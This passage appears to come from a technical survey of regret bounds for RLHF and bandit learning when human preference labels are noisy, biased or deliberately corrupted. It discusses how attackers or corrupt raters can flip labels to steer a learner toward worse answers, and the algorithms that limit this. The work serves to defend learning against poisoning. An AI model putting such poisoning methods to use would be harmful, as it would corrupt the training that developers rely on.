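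Suppose the learner does well in world A, with a regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes. Each showing of answer 2 adds 0.1 to the regret in that world, so the learner shows it about 1,000 times. It does the same in world B, so the raters there have to be wrong only about 1,000 times, by 0.2 each time, for an average total corruption of 200. A fixed limit on corruption would have to be somewhat higher, because the number of showings varies. In the other 9,000 or so episodes in world B, the learner shows the inferior answer 1, for a regret of about 900. As the number of episodes K increases, the corruption needed would grow roughly as √K and the regret as K.

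Extra raters make this worse for a learner that takes full advantage of them. With 100 honest raters, a learner could rely on their combined feedback and show answer 2 only 100 times, which would bring its regret in world A down to 10. In world B, a total corruption of 20 per rater is now enough to cause a regret of 990.

A learner can protect itself by trying answer 2 more often than the labels seem to justify, but this raises its regret in world A. It has to guess ω to decide how much more often to try answer 2.

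### A different standard of performance

Some results on corrupted bandits seem to contradict the floor of order C. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) gives an algorithm for a finite set of options whose regret, for a fixed problem, grows only with √C. With C = 10,000, that would mean 100 instead of 10,000, before constants.

The difference is how the learner is judged. In their model, corruption changes the losses that the learner incurs, and the learner competes with the best fixed option under those losses. If an adversary gives two options equal losses, choosing the wrong one adds no regret. If the learner in the two worlds of Shi and colleagues were similarly judged by how often the raters like its answers, it would have no regret, because the raters like both answers equally. Regret of order ω arises because the learner is judged by the ideal oracle's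 standard but never receives the oracle's feedback.

Zhao and Tan find that corruption can substantially increase regret even under their more lenient standard. They construct problems in which the best option leads the next best by a small gap Δ, and every algorithm has regret of at least order √(C/Δ), capped at √T, in some corrupted version. Without corruption, these problems can be easy, because the learner can identify the best option with little regret. A rough explanation for the rate is that a total corruption of C can hide a gap of Δ for C/Δ rounds, and noise alone can cause regret of order √(C/Δ) over that many rounds.

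With infinitely many options, some may have losses arbitrarily close to the best option's. For one such problem, Zhao and Tan prove a lower bound of order C^(2/3) when C is about √T. Over a million rounds, with C = 1,000, C^(2/3) is 100, about three times √C. So even the milder rate of √C can't be achieved for every problem.

For RLHF, the stricter standard is usually the right one. A developer training a medical assistant wants correct advice and uses raters' approval only as a means of finding it. If approval were the goal, the raters' shared tastes would be part of that goal.

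### Fixed datasets

In offline RLHF, the learner can't return to a suspicious answer and ask for more labels. The usual model of corruption is also different, because an attacker sees the whole dataset and may change any ε fraction of it.

The ten-answer example again gives a simple lower bound. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons with the reference, 1,000 for each answer, and the good answer has won 600 of its comparisons while the others have each won about 500. An attacker who may change 1% of the labels can turn 100 of the good answer's wins into losses, which removes its lead of 0.1. The learner then has to guess among ten answers that look the same, and its choice falls short of the good answer by 0.09 on average. If the attacker spread the 100 changes evenly across the answers, each win rate would move by at most one percentage point.

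If d answers are equally represented, each has a share 1/d of the data, so an attacker who can change a fraction ε of all the labels can change a fraction dε of the labels for one answer, which hides a lead of dε. As long as ε stays the same, no learning method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of dε, however large the dataset. Collecting ten labels per comparison instead of one doesn't help if the attacker can still change 1% of them.

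Collecting more labels does help if the attacker can change only a fixed number of them. If the attacker changes ζ of n labels, the corrupted fraction is ζ/n and the floor is of the order of dζ/n. The 100 changed labels that hid a lead of 0.1 among 10,000 labels can hide a lead of only 0.01 among 100,000. An online learner facing a total corruption of C has a similar floor, dC/K, on its average regret.

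The damage depends heavily on how often the good answer appears in the data. If it appears in only 100 of the 10,000 comparisons, the attacker can alter every one of them with the same 100 changes. By corrupting a fraction ε of the dataset, the attacker can then hide a lead of ε divided by the good answer's share of the data, up to the largest lead possible.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, use a more general measure of coverage. They represent outputs by features and measure how much the compared outputs differ in each direction of the feature space. In the ten-answer example, where each answer has its own feature, the least coverage in any direction is 1/10. Their guarantee contains nearly ε divided by the coverage, or nearly 10ε in the example. Their setting involves several agents, each with its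 own goal. Each comparison has one label per agent, so these labels aren't repeated opinions about a single goal, and the guarantee gets worse as the number of agents grows.

When the data cover every direction, Nika and colleagues describe the nearly linear dependence on ε as optimal, in line with earlier results for reinforcement learning from corrupted datasets. Their bound grows with √ε under a weaker condition, where the data have to cover only a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) and the policies that result when one agent deviates from it.

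They report similar rates for a single agent. Mandal and colleagues first obtained a shortfall of order ε^(1/4) for preference data under weak coverage, then improved it to √ε with a different optimisation method. If an attacker changes 1% of the data, then ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32. A guarantee could be useful at one of these rates and useless at another. But the improvement came from a better algorithm, so ε^(1/4) was never a limit set by the data. Nika and colleagues don't claim that √ε is optimal, and the floor derived above is only linear in ε. Better algorithms might therefore still help when coverage is weak.

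More feedback can't remove the corruption term altogether. For fixed coverage and a fixed number of agents, the guarantees in the well-covered case consist of a term close to ε (the corrupt share of the data) and a noise term that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Constants aside, the two terms are equal at about 1/ε² comparisons, the same number as for raters with a standing bias of ε. If 1% of the data are corrupt, that is about 10,000 comparisons. Beyond about 40,000, the noise term is below 0.005, so reducing the corrupt share from 1% to 0.5% improves the guarantee more than any number of additional comparisons of the same quality.

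## Algorithms that reach the bounds, and where the match is incomplete

Averaging the labels of M raters and treating the average as a more precise version of the ideal oracle's judgment works well when noise is the only problem. If the feedback is corrupted, averaging can fail badly, and it fails sooner with more raters.

### How plain pooling fails

Many bandit algorithms are optimistic. They score each answer by its average win rate so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and show the answer with the highest score. An answer's bonus shrinks as it receives labels, so the learner keeps trying answers it has rarely shown and drops those that have clearly lost. A typical bonus after n showings to M raters is √(ln K/(Mn)). With this bonus and honest labels, an answer's score almost never falls below its true win rate.

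In the ten-answer example, there are 10,000 episodes, 100 raters and a good answer that beats the reference 60% of the time. If a display fault leaves the good answer blank the first time the learner shows it, and all 100 raters reject it, its average win rate is 0 and its bonus is √(9.2/100), or 0.30, for a total score of 0.30. The other nine answers have true win rates of 0.5, so their scores almost certainly stay above 0.5. The learner then never shows the good answer again and loses about 1,000, although each rater's total corruption is only 0.6.

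The good answer would have to be blank the first four times with ten raters, and the first 37 times with one rater. The bonus accounts only for noise, so extra raters make the learner more confident in a wrong average.

Shi and colleagues quantify this danger. They state that on some problem, plain pooling with noise-only bonuses has regret of at least order min(ω√K, K). Their proof turns the preference problem into a linear bandit and shows that averaging doesn't reduce corruption that all the sources share, but for the rate itself they cite earlier papers instead of constructing an example. One of these papers, by He and colleagues, gives C√K only as an upper bound on the regret of earlier methods. He and colleagues' theorem about learners that don't know C does imply a loss of order K for plain pooling with one source, but only when C is at least of order √K.

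So the cited bound doesn't prove the claim for smaller ω. The claim is probably still true, and the blank answer suggests that it is too weak, because the learner loses 1,000 in that example while ω√K is 60.

### Where the factor √K comes from

A learner that knows ω can enlarge its bonuses. In the ten-answer problem, corruption can move an average over n showings by at most ω/n, so adding ω/n to the bonus is enough to keep the score above the true win rate. Regret is then at most about twice the sum of the bonuses. For each answer the added parts come to ω(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is ω times a logarithm. Over d answers, and ignoring logarithms, the total regret is at most of the order of

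√(dK/M) + dω.

Plain averages with bonuses of the right size can therefore reach both lower bounds for this problem, including the bound of (d − 1)ω/2 that applies when sources can change over time.

The difficulty starts when answers share features. A language model rarely produces the same answer thousands of times, so the learner has to generalize from one output to another. Suppose the ideal oracle's win probability is 1/2 plus a weighted sum of d features, and the learner estimates the coefficients by regression. Let x be the feature vector of an output, measured relative to the reference. The learner's uncertainty about x is

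‖x‖ = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ = λI + the sum of xxᵀ over past comparisons,

and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the regression stable. With ten separate answers, each its own feature, and λ = 1, the uncertainty is 1 for an answer the learner has never shown and 0.1 for one it has shown 99 times.

A corrupted label does the most damage where uncertainty is high, because few other labels contradict it. In the worst case, all the corruption falls on such comparisons and shifts the estimate by an amount of order ω. The learner doesn't know which features are affected, so it has to enlarge its margin for every output by a factor that includes ω, which adds to its regret in every episode. The uncertainties over K episodes sum to at most order √(dK), which gives a corruption term of ω√(dK). For d = 10, ω = 20 and K = 10,000, this term is about 6,300, compared with 200 for dω.

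An earlier method by Bogunovic and colleagues avoids this by planning which options to show, so that no direction stays uncertain for long. As He and colleagues point out, the method needs the same finite set of options in every round, so it can't handle prompts that change, and it adds a term of order C².

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

He and colleagues instead change how much each comparison counts in the regression. Its weight is

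w = min(1, α/‖x‖),

where α is a threshold that the developer sets. A comparison with uncertainty below α gets full weight. Above α, the weight falls in proportion, so w‖x‖ never exceeds α. A unit of corruption can then shift the estimate by at most α, wherever it falls, and a total corruption of ω by at most αω.

In the ten-answer example with α = 0.05, the first comparison involving an answer gets a twentieth of full weight. The learner has to show an answer about 760 times before its comparisons get full weight. A blank display the first time an answer is shown would hardly matter, because later labels soon outweigh it.

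The weights depend only on how much the learner has already seen, and all M labels for a comparison get the same weight. The method therefore doesn't give less weight to labels that look suspicious or identify which raters are reliable.

### From one source to many

He and colleagues analyze a single source, but their theorem accounts for the noise level, so one can derive a version for M sources using three facts that Shi and colleagues prove about averaged labels. First, a single label has variance at most 1/4, so the average of M independent labels has variance at most 1/(4M). Second, the average satisfies the same limit ω on total corruption as each source. Third, fitting all the labels separately gives the same estimate as fitting the averages. The learner can therefore treat the M raters as one rater with noise of size 1/(2√M) and corruption ω.

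The first step of the derivation is the confidence radius β. With high probability, the learner's prediction for any output is within β‖x‖ of the truth, where, apart from logarithms and a small term from λ,

β ≈ √(d/M) + αω.

The first term comes from noise and the second from corruption. Setting α = √(d/M)/ω makes them equal, so β is on the order of √(d/M) and no longer grows with ω.

The second step adds up the regret, which is at most 2β‖x‖ in each episode. In episodes with full weight, the uncertainties sum to at most the order of √(dK), as before. In the other episodes w = α/‖x‖, so ‖x‖ equals w‖x‖²/α. The weighted squares w‖x‖² sum to at most the order of d, because every comparison reduces the uncertainty about later ones like it. These episodes therefore contribute at most d/α, and

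regret ≲ β(√(dK) + d/α) ≈ d√(K/M) + dω.

With ten features, ten raters, ω = 20 and K = 10,000, the two terms are 316 and 200. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that β is at least 1, which is false when there are many raters. Handling that case separately fixes this and adds a term of order d, which is negligible as long as there are fewer raters than episodes.

If the threshold α is too large, corruption has too much influence, and as α goes to infinity the method becomes plain pooling. If α is too small, the learner discounts good evidence and takes too long to learn.

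For problems in which the best option leads every other by at least Δ, He and colleagues also give a bound, which the same substitution turns into d²/(MΔ) + dω. As in the earlier example with a fixed lead of 0.1, the noise term falls as 1/M rather than 1/√M, while the corruption term doesn't change. With d = 10, Δ = 0.1 and ω = 20, the two terms are equal at about five raters, ignoring constants. When the best option has a clear lead, the first few raters therefore help more and additional raters help less.

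### Curved link functions

The derivation assumes that win probabilities are linear in the features. In the Bradley-Terry model, this holds only approximately, and only near ties. Di and colleagues handle curved link functions in a dueling bandit where up to C labels are flipped. Their algorithm uses the same weights but fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. It favors pairs whose estimated rewards are high and whose difference in reward is uncertain.

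Its regret over T rounds matches, up to logarithmic factors, their lower bound of order (d√T + dC)/κ, where κ is again the smallest slope of the link function.

For the Bradley-Terry model, their second algorithm removes 1/κ from the √T term but adds a term of order d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ), where B is the limit on the size of rewards. The added term doesn't grow with T, but it can be very large. With ten features and B = 1, it is about 10,000, and the second algorithm's guarantee becomes better than the first's after roughly 14,000 rounds. With B = 3, it is about 150 million, and the second guarantee becomes better only after more than a billion rounds. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, but no plausible constant would make the improvement useful for B = 3 in a project of ordinary size.

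### The weights under attack

Di and colleagues report that their first algorithm did better than existing dueling-bandit algorithms on synthetic data under several kinds of attack. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) adapts these attacks to a different goal, maximizing the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward over the worst fraction q of outcomes. This goal would suit a medical assistant whose worst answers matter more than its typical ones.

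For a single source that compares each output with a fixed reference, and with known effects of the learner's actions, their main bound is of the order of

(d/κ)√(K/q) + dC/(κq).

If q is 0.2, the noise term is √5 (about 2.2) times as large as for the ordinary average. The corruption term is five times as large, because an error confined to the worst fifth of outcomes counts five times as much when the average covers only that fifth. The corruption term therefore starts to exceed the noise term at a smaller C, about √(qK). For K = 10,000 that is 45 flipped labels, compared with 100 for the ordinary average. Ni and Lai prove no lower bound, so a better algorithm might reduce either term.

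Their simulations had two-step episodes. The learner chose one of nine controllers, which then led to one of four outcomes. Rewards depended on two features, q was 0.2, and each run lasted 6,000 episodes. In the main comparison an adversary could flip 20 labels, using one of four strategies: greedy, random, based on the true rewards, or aimed at promoting a particular wrong choice. Ni and Lai compared their weighted learner with an unweighted one that guarded against corruption by using a wider confidence radius. They averaged the regret over ten trials for each attack:

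| | Weighted | Unweighted, wider radius |
|---|---|---|
| Known effects of actions | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
| Unknown effects of actions | 3,559–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |

The ranges cover the four attacks. When the effects of actions were known, the weighted learner had the lower regret in every trial. This is good evidence that weighting works better than widening the radius, at least on this small problem.

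The experiment is weaker evidence for guarding against corruption at all. Ni and Lai also ran a learner that ignored corruption, and it could end up with lower regret than the protected ones. Its confidence set was too narrow. When the effects of actions were known, the true reward fell outside the set in two of ten trials with 60 flips and in all ten with 80. But a narrow set also means less exploration, which can lower regret. The protected learners used the radii from the theory without scaling them down, and even the better one had an average regret of more than 0.4 per episode. Its guarantee covers attacks much worse than the four tested, so in these runs the developer accepts higher regret for protection that isn't needed.

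### An algorithm for longer episodes

Shi and colleagues extend the weighting idea to episodes with many steps, where the effects of the learner's actions on its surroundings may be unknown. Their algorithm, RL-MSIP (reinforcement learning from multi-source imperfect preferences), repeats four steps.

1. It fits a reward function to the labels collected so far, giving less weight to uncertain comparisons. It also keeps a confidence set of other reward functions that predict nearly the same win probabilities on past comparisons.
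2. It estimates how actions change the surroundings, again with weights. Raters can't corrupt these observations directly, but their labels influence which policies the learner tries and hence which observations it collects.
3. It computes an optimistic score for each policy. The score is the predicted win rate against the reference policy, plus bonuses for uncertainty about the comparison and about the course of both runs. The learner carries out the policy with the highest score.
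4. It thins out the history. It keeps a past sample with a probability p that depends on how much the sample can influence the fit, and counts each one it keeps 1/p times, so that the totals stay correct on average.

When the learner knows how its actions affect its surroundings and the reward is linear in d features of the whole episode, the theorem shows that regret is at most of order d√(K/M) + dω, the same rate as in the derivation from He and colleagues.

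When the learner has to estimate those effects too, the bound becomes

d√(K/M) + (d + Hd_P)ω + √(H²d_P³K),

where H is the number of steps and d_P the number of features that describe the surroundings. The last term doesn't contain M. Ten raters give ten opinions about a run, but the learner has still seen the surroundings respond only once. With H = 2, ten features of each kind and K = 10,000, the last term is about 6,300, while the first falls from 1,000 with one rater to 316 with ten. Before constants, and leaving out corruption, ten raters reduce the sum by only about 9%. The abstract of the paper leaves out the √(H²d_P³K) term.

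RL-MSIP is more a tool for proving theorems than a program one could run. Step 3 requires a search over all policies. Shi and colleagues write that the subproblems are convex in the linear setting, which would let standard methods find the best solution. However, a squared error passed through the Bradley-Terry curve isn't convex. For general reward functions, step 4 also adds HKε to the regret, where ε is the error it tolerates. To keep this below √(K/M) with H = 1, ten raters and 10,000 episodes, ε has to be at most about 1/316. With ε that small, the sampling rule would keep nearly all the comparisons in the ten-answer example.

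### How closely the bounds match

When the effects of actions are known, the upper and lower bounds of Shi and colleagues depend on K, M and ω in the same way but differ in their dependence on d, the number of features or answers. The upper bound is d√(K/M) + dω, and the lower bound is the larger of √(dK/M) and ω. The upper bound is therefore larger by a factor of √d in the noise term and d in the corruption term. In the example, where d = 10, these factors are about 3.2 and 10.

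Most of this gap arises because the two bounds cover different problems. The lower bound uses d separate answers, for which plain averages with enlarged bonuses already achieve √(dK/M). The upper bound also covers harder problems, in which far more than d answers share d features. He and colleagues quote a lower bound of order d√K for one such problem, with a single source and every point of a d-dimensional ball as an option. Labels near a tie carry as much information as the noisy rewards in that bound, up to a constant factor. The bound for M sources is then of order d√(K/M), by the earlier argument that one rater can imitate M raters if shown each choice M times. For corruption, the floor of order dω applies to both kinds of problem if sources can change their errors over time.

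| Problem | Upper bound | Lower bound | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| d separate answers | √(dK/M) + dω | √(dK/M) and dω | Logarithms |
| Many answers, d shared features | d√(K/M) + dω | d√(K/M) and dω | Logarithms |
| Unknown effects of actions | d√(K/M) + (d + Hd_P)ω + √(H²d_P³K) | √K and ω | Powers of d, d_P and H |

In the shared-feature case with biases that never change, the weighted algorithm's corruption term is √d times as large as that of methods designed for steady errors. He and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can achieve the best rate for both steady and changing biases.

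The √K in the last row of the table needs an argument, since the lower bound that Shi and colleagues state for this case is only the larger of √(dHK/M) and ω. Suppose the learner picks one of ten doors, each leading to a good room or a bad room. Nine doors lead to the good room half the time, and the tenth does so slightly more often. The learner sees which room it ends up in, and the raters judge only the room, so their labels tell it nothing more about the doors, however many raters there are. The noise proof therefore applies as if there were only one rater. If the ideal oracle prefers the good room to the reference three times in four and the bad room one time in four, the floor over 10,000 episodes is about 23. That is half the earlier value of 45, but well above the noise floor of 4.5 for 100 honest raters. A better algorithm might reduce the powers of H and d_P, but it can't make the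 √K term shrink as M grows.

The factor √H in the stated lower bound is another weak point. If d meant the same thing in both bounds, then when the effects of actions are known and H is larger than d, the lower bound √(dHK/M) would exceed the upper bound d√(K/M), which is impossible. The extra difficulty of long episodes must therefore come from not knowing the effects of actions or from having more features, but Shi and colleagues don't work this out.

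The proof of RL-MSIP's upper bound also has a gap. The squared confidence radius contains a term of order ωd. Adding up the bonuses in the standard way would then give regret of order d√(ωK), which is about 22 times dω when ω = 20 and K = 10,000. Shi and colleagues say that the weights prevent this, but they only outline that step and refer to the method of earlier papers. For single-step problems with linear win probabilities, the derivation from He and colleagues avoids the problem because ω drops out of the radius. The claim that dω is achievable is therefore much better supported for that case than for general reward functions and long episodes.

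### Which case resembles a language model

Shi and colleagues don't say which of their cases fits a language model, but a model that answers a single prompt clearly fits the one where the effects of actions are known. Each action adds a token, a word or piece of a word, to the text, so the result is fully predictable. The bound without the extra √K term therefore applies. Prompts can differ from round to round, since He and colleagues allow a new set of options each time, as long as the same features describe them all.

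A model that holds a conversation or uses tools can't fully predict what the user will reply or what a web search will return, and adding raters doesn't improve those predictions. A developer training such a model may therefore gain more from collecting more conversations than from collecting more ratings of each one.

Even in the easier case, the guarantee requires a lot of data. Regret can never exceed K, so a bound of d√(K/M) is informative only if the total number of labels, KM, exceeds d². A reward model with 1,000 features would need more than a million labels, and constants and logarithms would raise that number.

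### Guessing the amount of corruption

The threshold α depends on ω, which developers don't know. The simplest solution is to replace ω with a guess. If the guess is at least as large as the true value, the regret bound holds with the guess in place of ω. If the guess is too small, the bound may fail, leaving only the trivial limit of K.

Shi and colleagues suggest guessing √(K/M) for ω, the total corruption. The corruption term is then no larger than the noise term, so guarding against corruption doesn't worsen the rate. But the guess covers less corruption as the number of raters grows. With 10,000 episodes, it covers a total corruption of 100 with one rater, 32 with ten and 10 with 100. If the true ω is 20, the developer has a valid guarantee with ten raters but loses it with 100.

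A developer with 100 raters could keep the guess at 100. With ten features, the guarantee would be on the order of 100 + 1,000 instead of 100 + 100. That is slightly more than the 1,000 that a single rater's noise would contribute, so protecting against corruption that may not exist uses up most of the benefit of hiring 100 raters.

No algorithm can escape this trade-off if sources can choose when to err. The earlier result by He and colleagues for near-optimal learners is a special case of this limit. A learner whose regret on clean feedback is at most R can break down once C reaches the order of R/d. The algorithm by He and colleagues tolerates a C of that order for every achievable R, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues leave to future work an algorithm that has the same rates without being told ω, but no such algorithm can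 exist under their assumptions, which let a source's errors depend on the history.

The situation is better if sources must fix their distortions before the learner makes each choice, so they can't react to what it shows. In that case, a general method by Wei and colleagues from 2022 turns algorithms that need to know the amount of corruption into ones that don't. Combined with the weighted algorithm, it gives regret of order d√K + dC′ for one source. Here C′ is corruption in the older sense, which also counts distortions of options that the learner doesn't pick.

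This is consistent with the earlier example, in which raters underrated answer 2 by 0.2 and the learner seldom tried it. The learner encountered a total corruption of only about 200, but C′ includes the 0.2 from all 10,000 episodes, for a total of 2,000. Under any persistent bias, C′ grows in proportion to K. The method therefore helps mainly with temporary errors, such as a misunderstood instruction that the developer soon corrects.

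## Shared errors, independent errors and a few bad sources

The proof that regret of order ω is unavoidable uses sources that all make the same mistake. Real raters' mistakes usually vary more. Some raters overrate long answers, others underrate them, and one or two may rate answers without reading them. Adding raters can reduce such errors, but how much depends on how similar the errors are.

### Biases that partly cancel

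Suppose a developer draws M raters at random from a large pool and shows them all the same pair of outputs. On this pair, rater m's probability differs from the ideal oracle's by b + e_m, where b is the average bias in the pool and e_m is her personal deviation from it. The deviations are independent, average zero and have variance s². The panel's bias is b plus the average of the M deviations. When one squares this sum and takes the expectation, the cross term vanishes, which leaves

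b² + s²/M.

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the shared bias b. If the pool overrates a long answer by two percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of ten points, the typical error is about ten points for a single rater, 2.8 for a panel of 25 and 2.2 for a panel of 100, and it never falls below two, however large the panel.

The limit ω does not account for this cancellation. Over 10,000 episodes with this pair, a rater who is off by ten points has a total corruption of 1,000. With ω = 1,000, the floor on regret is 500 regardless of the number of raters. But the average opinion of 100 raters has a total corruption of about 220, and the upper bound derived earlier for weighted regression requires a limit only on the corruption of the average. The floor still holds for the class as a whole, but a developer who draws raters at random from a pool with little shared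 bias is unlikely to get the worst case, in which the raters are identical.

If the shared bias is zero, noise and bias both shrink as 1/√M. Their ratio then doesn't depend on M, so there is no crossover after which more raters stop helping.

Personal biases also change the choice between more raters and more labels from each. For unbiased raters, only the total number of labels mattered. Now suppose the developer buys 1,000 labels on one pair from the pool above. Label noise adds about 0.25/1,000 to the expected squared error however the developer divides the work, but the personal biases average out only across raters:

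| Raters | Labels from each | Typical error of the estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.026 |

These errors are for a pair of answers that the developer chose in advance. A learner searches for the answer with the highest score, so it tends to find answers that the panel overrates. In the ten-answer example, suppose the pool has no shared bias but each rater has an independent bias on every answer, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one rater, the largest upward bias among the nine mediocre answers averages about 0.15, which is more than the good answer's lead of 0.1. With ten raters, it averages about 0.05. Among 10,000 mediocre answers, though, the largest is nearly four standard deviations of the panel's average bias, or about 0.12 even with ten raters. The more answers a learner can choose from, the more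 raters it needs to keep independent biases from misleading it.

### What a correlated panel is worth

Raters can also err together without having a lasting bias. An ambiguous prompt may lead most of them to favour the worse answer, and another prompt may shift their errors in the opposite direction. These errors average out over many prompts, but hiring more raters for the same prompt removes only part of them.

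Let every label's error have variance v, and let the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of M labels is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances of size ρv, divided by M²:

v(1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M.

Independent raters would give v/M. The panel is therefore as precise as

M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent raters, which is its effective number of sources. As M grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it, a limit that Clemen and Winkler published in 1985.

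| Raters (M) | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

Even a small correlation between raters' labels requires a sizable common shift in their probabilities, because a single label is mostly noise. Near a tie, a label's variance is about 0.25, so the shift must have a standard deviation of about 0.16 to produce a correlation of 0.1, and about 0.27 to produce a correlation of 0.3. Such shifts count as corruption, not as violations of the independence that Shi and colleagues assume.

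If these shifts are independent from one comparison to the next, the developer should spend the budget on more comparisons rather than more raters per comparison. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,500 independent labels if 20 raters label each of 500 prompts, and to about 4,500 if five raters label each of 2,000 prompts. Adding raters to each comparison can divide the noise term in the regret by at most √(1/ρ), which is 3.2 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.8 at ρ = 0.3.

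When correlations differ between pairs of raters, the formula still holds for a plain average if ρ is the average correlation and all errors have the same variance. But a plain average may be a poor choice. For example, if 19 copies of one AI judge always make the same errors, and one human makes independent errors that are equally large, the plain average of all 20 is as precise as 1.1 independent judges. Giving the human half the total weight raises this to two.

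### A corrupted minority

So far the errors have been of similar size across the panel, but a few raters may be wrong by any amount, because they are careless or want to steer the system. Suppose ten raters have each judged every answer 100 times. Eight are honest, and they favor the good answer in 60% of its comparisons and a particular mediocre one in 50%. The other two always vote against the good answer and for the mediocre one. In the pooled labels, the good answer wins 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of its comparisons and the mediocre one wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%, so the learner picks the wrong answer.

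If the developer knows which rater gave which label, she can compute a win rate for each rater separately and take the median of the ten. The good answer's median is about 0.58 and the mediocre one's is about 0.52, so the learner picks correctly. The spread of the honest raters' win rates limits how far the two attackers can push the median. That spread is about 0.05 with 100 labels from each rater and would be about 0.005 with 10,000. Hiring more raters doesn't narrow this spread, so some bias remains if a fifth of them are always corrupt.

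The same pattern holds in a much more general setting. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, study M sources that each supply n labelled examples for training a classifier. An attacker sees all the data, knows the learning algorithm and may replace everything that a fraction α of the sources supplied. The honest sources must be in the majority, and they must all draw their examples independently from the same distribution. Under these conditions, the classifier's error rate exceeds the best achievable one by at most, ignoring constants and logarithms,

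1/√((1 − α)Mn) + α/√n.

The first term is the error expected from the honest data alone, and the second is the error the attacker can still add. With ten sources, two of them corrupt, and 1,000 examples from each, the terms are about 0.011 and 0.006. An honest source using only its own data would have an error of order 0.032, so it gains from sharing data even though two of the other sources are corrupt.

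Their learner compares every pair of datasets by measuring the largest difference in error rate that any candidate classifier has between them. It keeps each source whose data are close, by this measure, to those of at least half the other sources, then trains on the data it kept. Honest sources pass because their data are similar. A corrupt source can pass only if its data resemble those of some honest source, so including it does little harm. The learner doesn't need to know α.

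The learner does need to know which source each example came from. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner that merges the data first can fail no matter how many examples it has. On some problem where a perfect classifier exists, the learner's error rate exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 1/20. For α = 0.2, that threshold is about 3%. The attacker controls the same sources as before, so the failure comes from discarding the source labels.

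Their general lower bound on the excess error is

√(d/(1280Mn)) + α/(16n),

where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. Some attack pushes any learner above this level with a probability of more than 1/64. If the corrupt fraction stays fixed, recruiting more sources can't bring the error to zero, and each source has to supply more data. If instead the number of corrupt sources stays fixed, α falls as M grows and the extra cost fades.

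The attack term falls as α/√n in the upper bound but as α/n in the lower bound. The lower bound is probably weaker because it covers every class that offers at least a minimal choice of classifiers. For estimating the mean of a Gaussian from several machines, Konstantinov and colleagues cite a lower bound that contains α/√n, so no method can beat that rate on every problem.

The constants in the upper bound are large. For the ten sources above, at 95% confidence, the bound on excess error is more than 0.3, even without the term for the flexibility of the classifiers. With 100,000 examples per source, the bound without that term falls to about 0.03. The bound is also weaker if the attacker can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt. The factor α is then replaced by its fourth root, which is 0.67 instead of 0.2 when a fifth of the sources are corrupt. Konstantinov and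 colleagues suspect that this is a flaw in their proof.

Honest raters seldom have identical opinions. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, allow for this when estimating a probability distribution, the simplest example being a win rate. Each source supplies n labels, and each honest source's probabilities may differ from the target by up to h. With enough sources, their algorithm has an error of order h + α/√n, where α is the fraction of sources that are corrupt. They prove this only for α below 1/900, though they say this limit can be relaxed slightly. Unlike the theorem by Konstantinov and colleagues, theirs allows honest sources to differ, but it requires a far larger honest majority.

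Their lower bound holds for any α below one half. For a single win rate, it means that no algorithm can reliably get closer to the truth than

h + α/√(8n),

even with infinitely many sources. If honest raters may be off by 0.05, a fifth of the panel is corrupt and each rater gives 100 labels, the floor is 0.05 + 0.007. Most of it comes from the honest raters.

The proof again uses two worlds. In one, honest raters favour an answer slightly less than half the time, and in the other slightly more. The two rates are so close that batches of n labels look nearly the same in both worlds, and the attackers supply whatever batches are needed to remove the remaining difference. In each world, the honest raters also all err by h towards one half, so the true win rates differ by more than the honest raters' labels show. Because the honest raters share this bias, filtering out outliers can't remove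 the h in the floor.

The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, which is not a problem for labels with only two values. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) and *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) study faster methods for larger sets of outcomes.

Once half the sources are corrupt, they can imitate a consistent honest group with a different opinion, and the learner cannot tell from the data which group is right. Qiao and Valiant mention two remedies from earlier work. The learner can return a short list of candidate answers, one of which is correct, or use a small amount of verified data.

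### Raters of unequal quality

Most raters are neither perfect nor malicious, and some are simply more careful than others. As before, a label from a rater who flips at random with probability η is worth about c² clean labels, where c = 1 − 2η is her quality. If a developer gives all raters equal weight, the average label is worth the square of their average quality. If she knows each rater's quality and weights the labels in proportion to it, the average label is worth the average of c², which is at least as large. In all three panels below, the average flip rate is 25%:

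| Panel | Value of a label, equal weights | Value of a label, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half flip 10%, half flip 40% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Half never flip, half toss coins | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The values are fractions of a clean label's information, for answers that are close to a tie. Knowing which raters are careful doesn't help in the first panel. In the second it helps as much as collecting about a third more labels, and in the third as much as collecting twice as many. If only one rater in five is careful and the rest answer at random, it helps as much as collecting five times as many.

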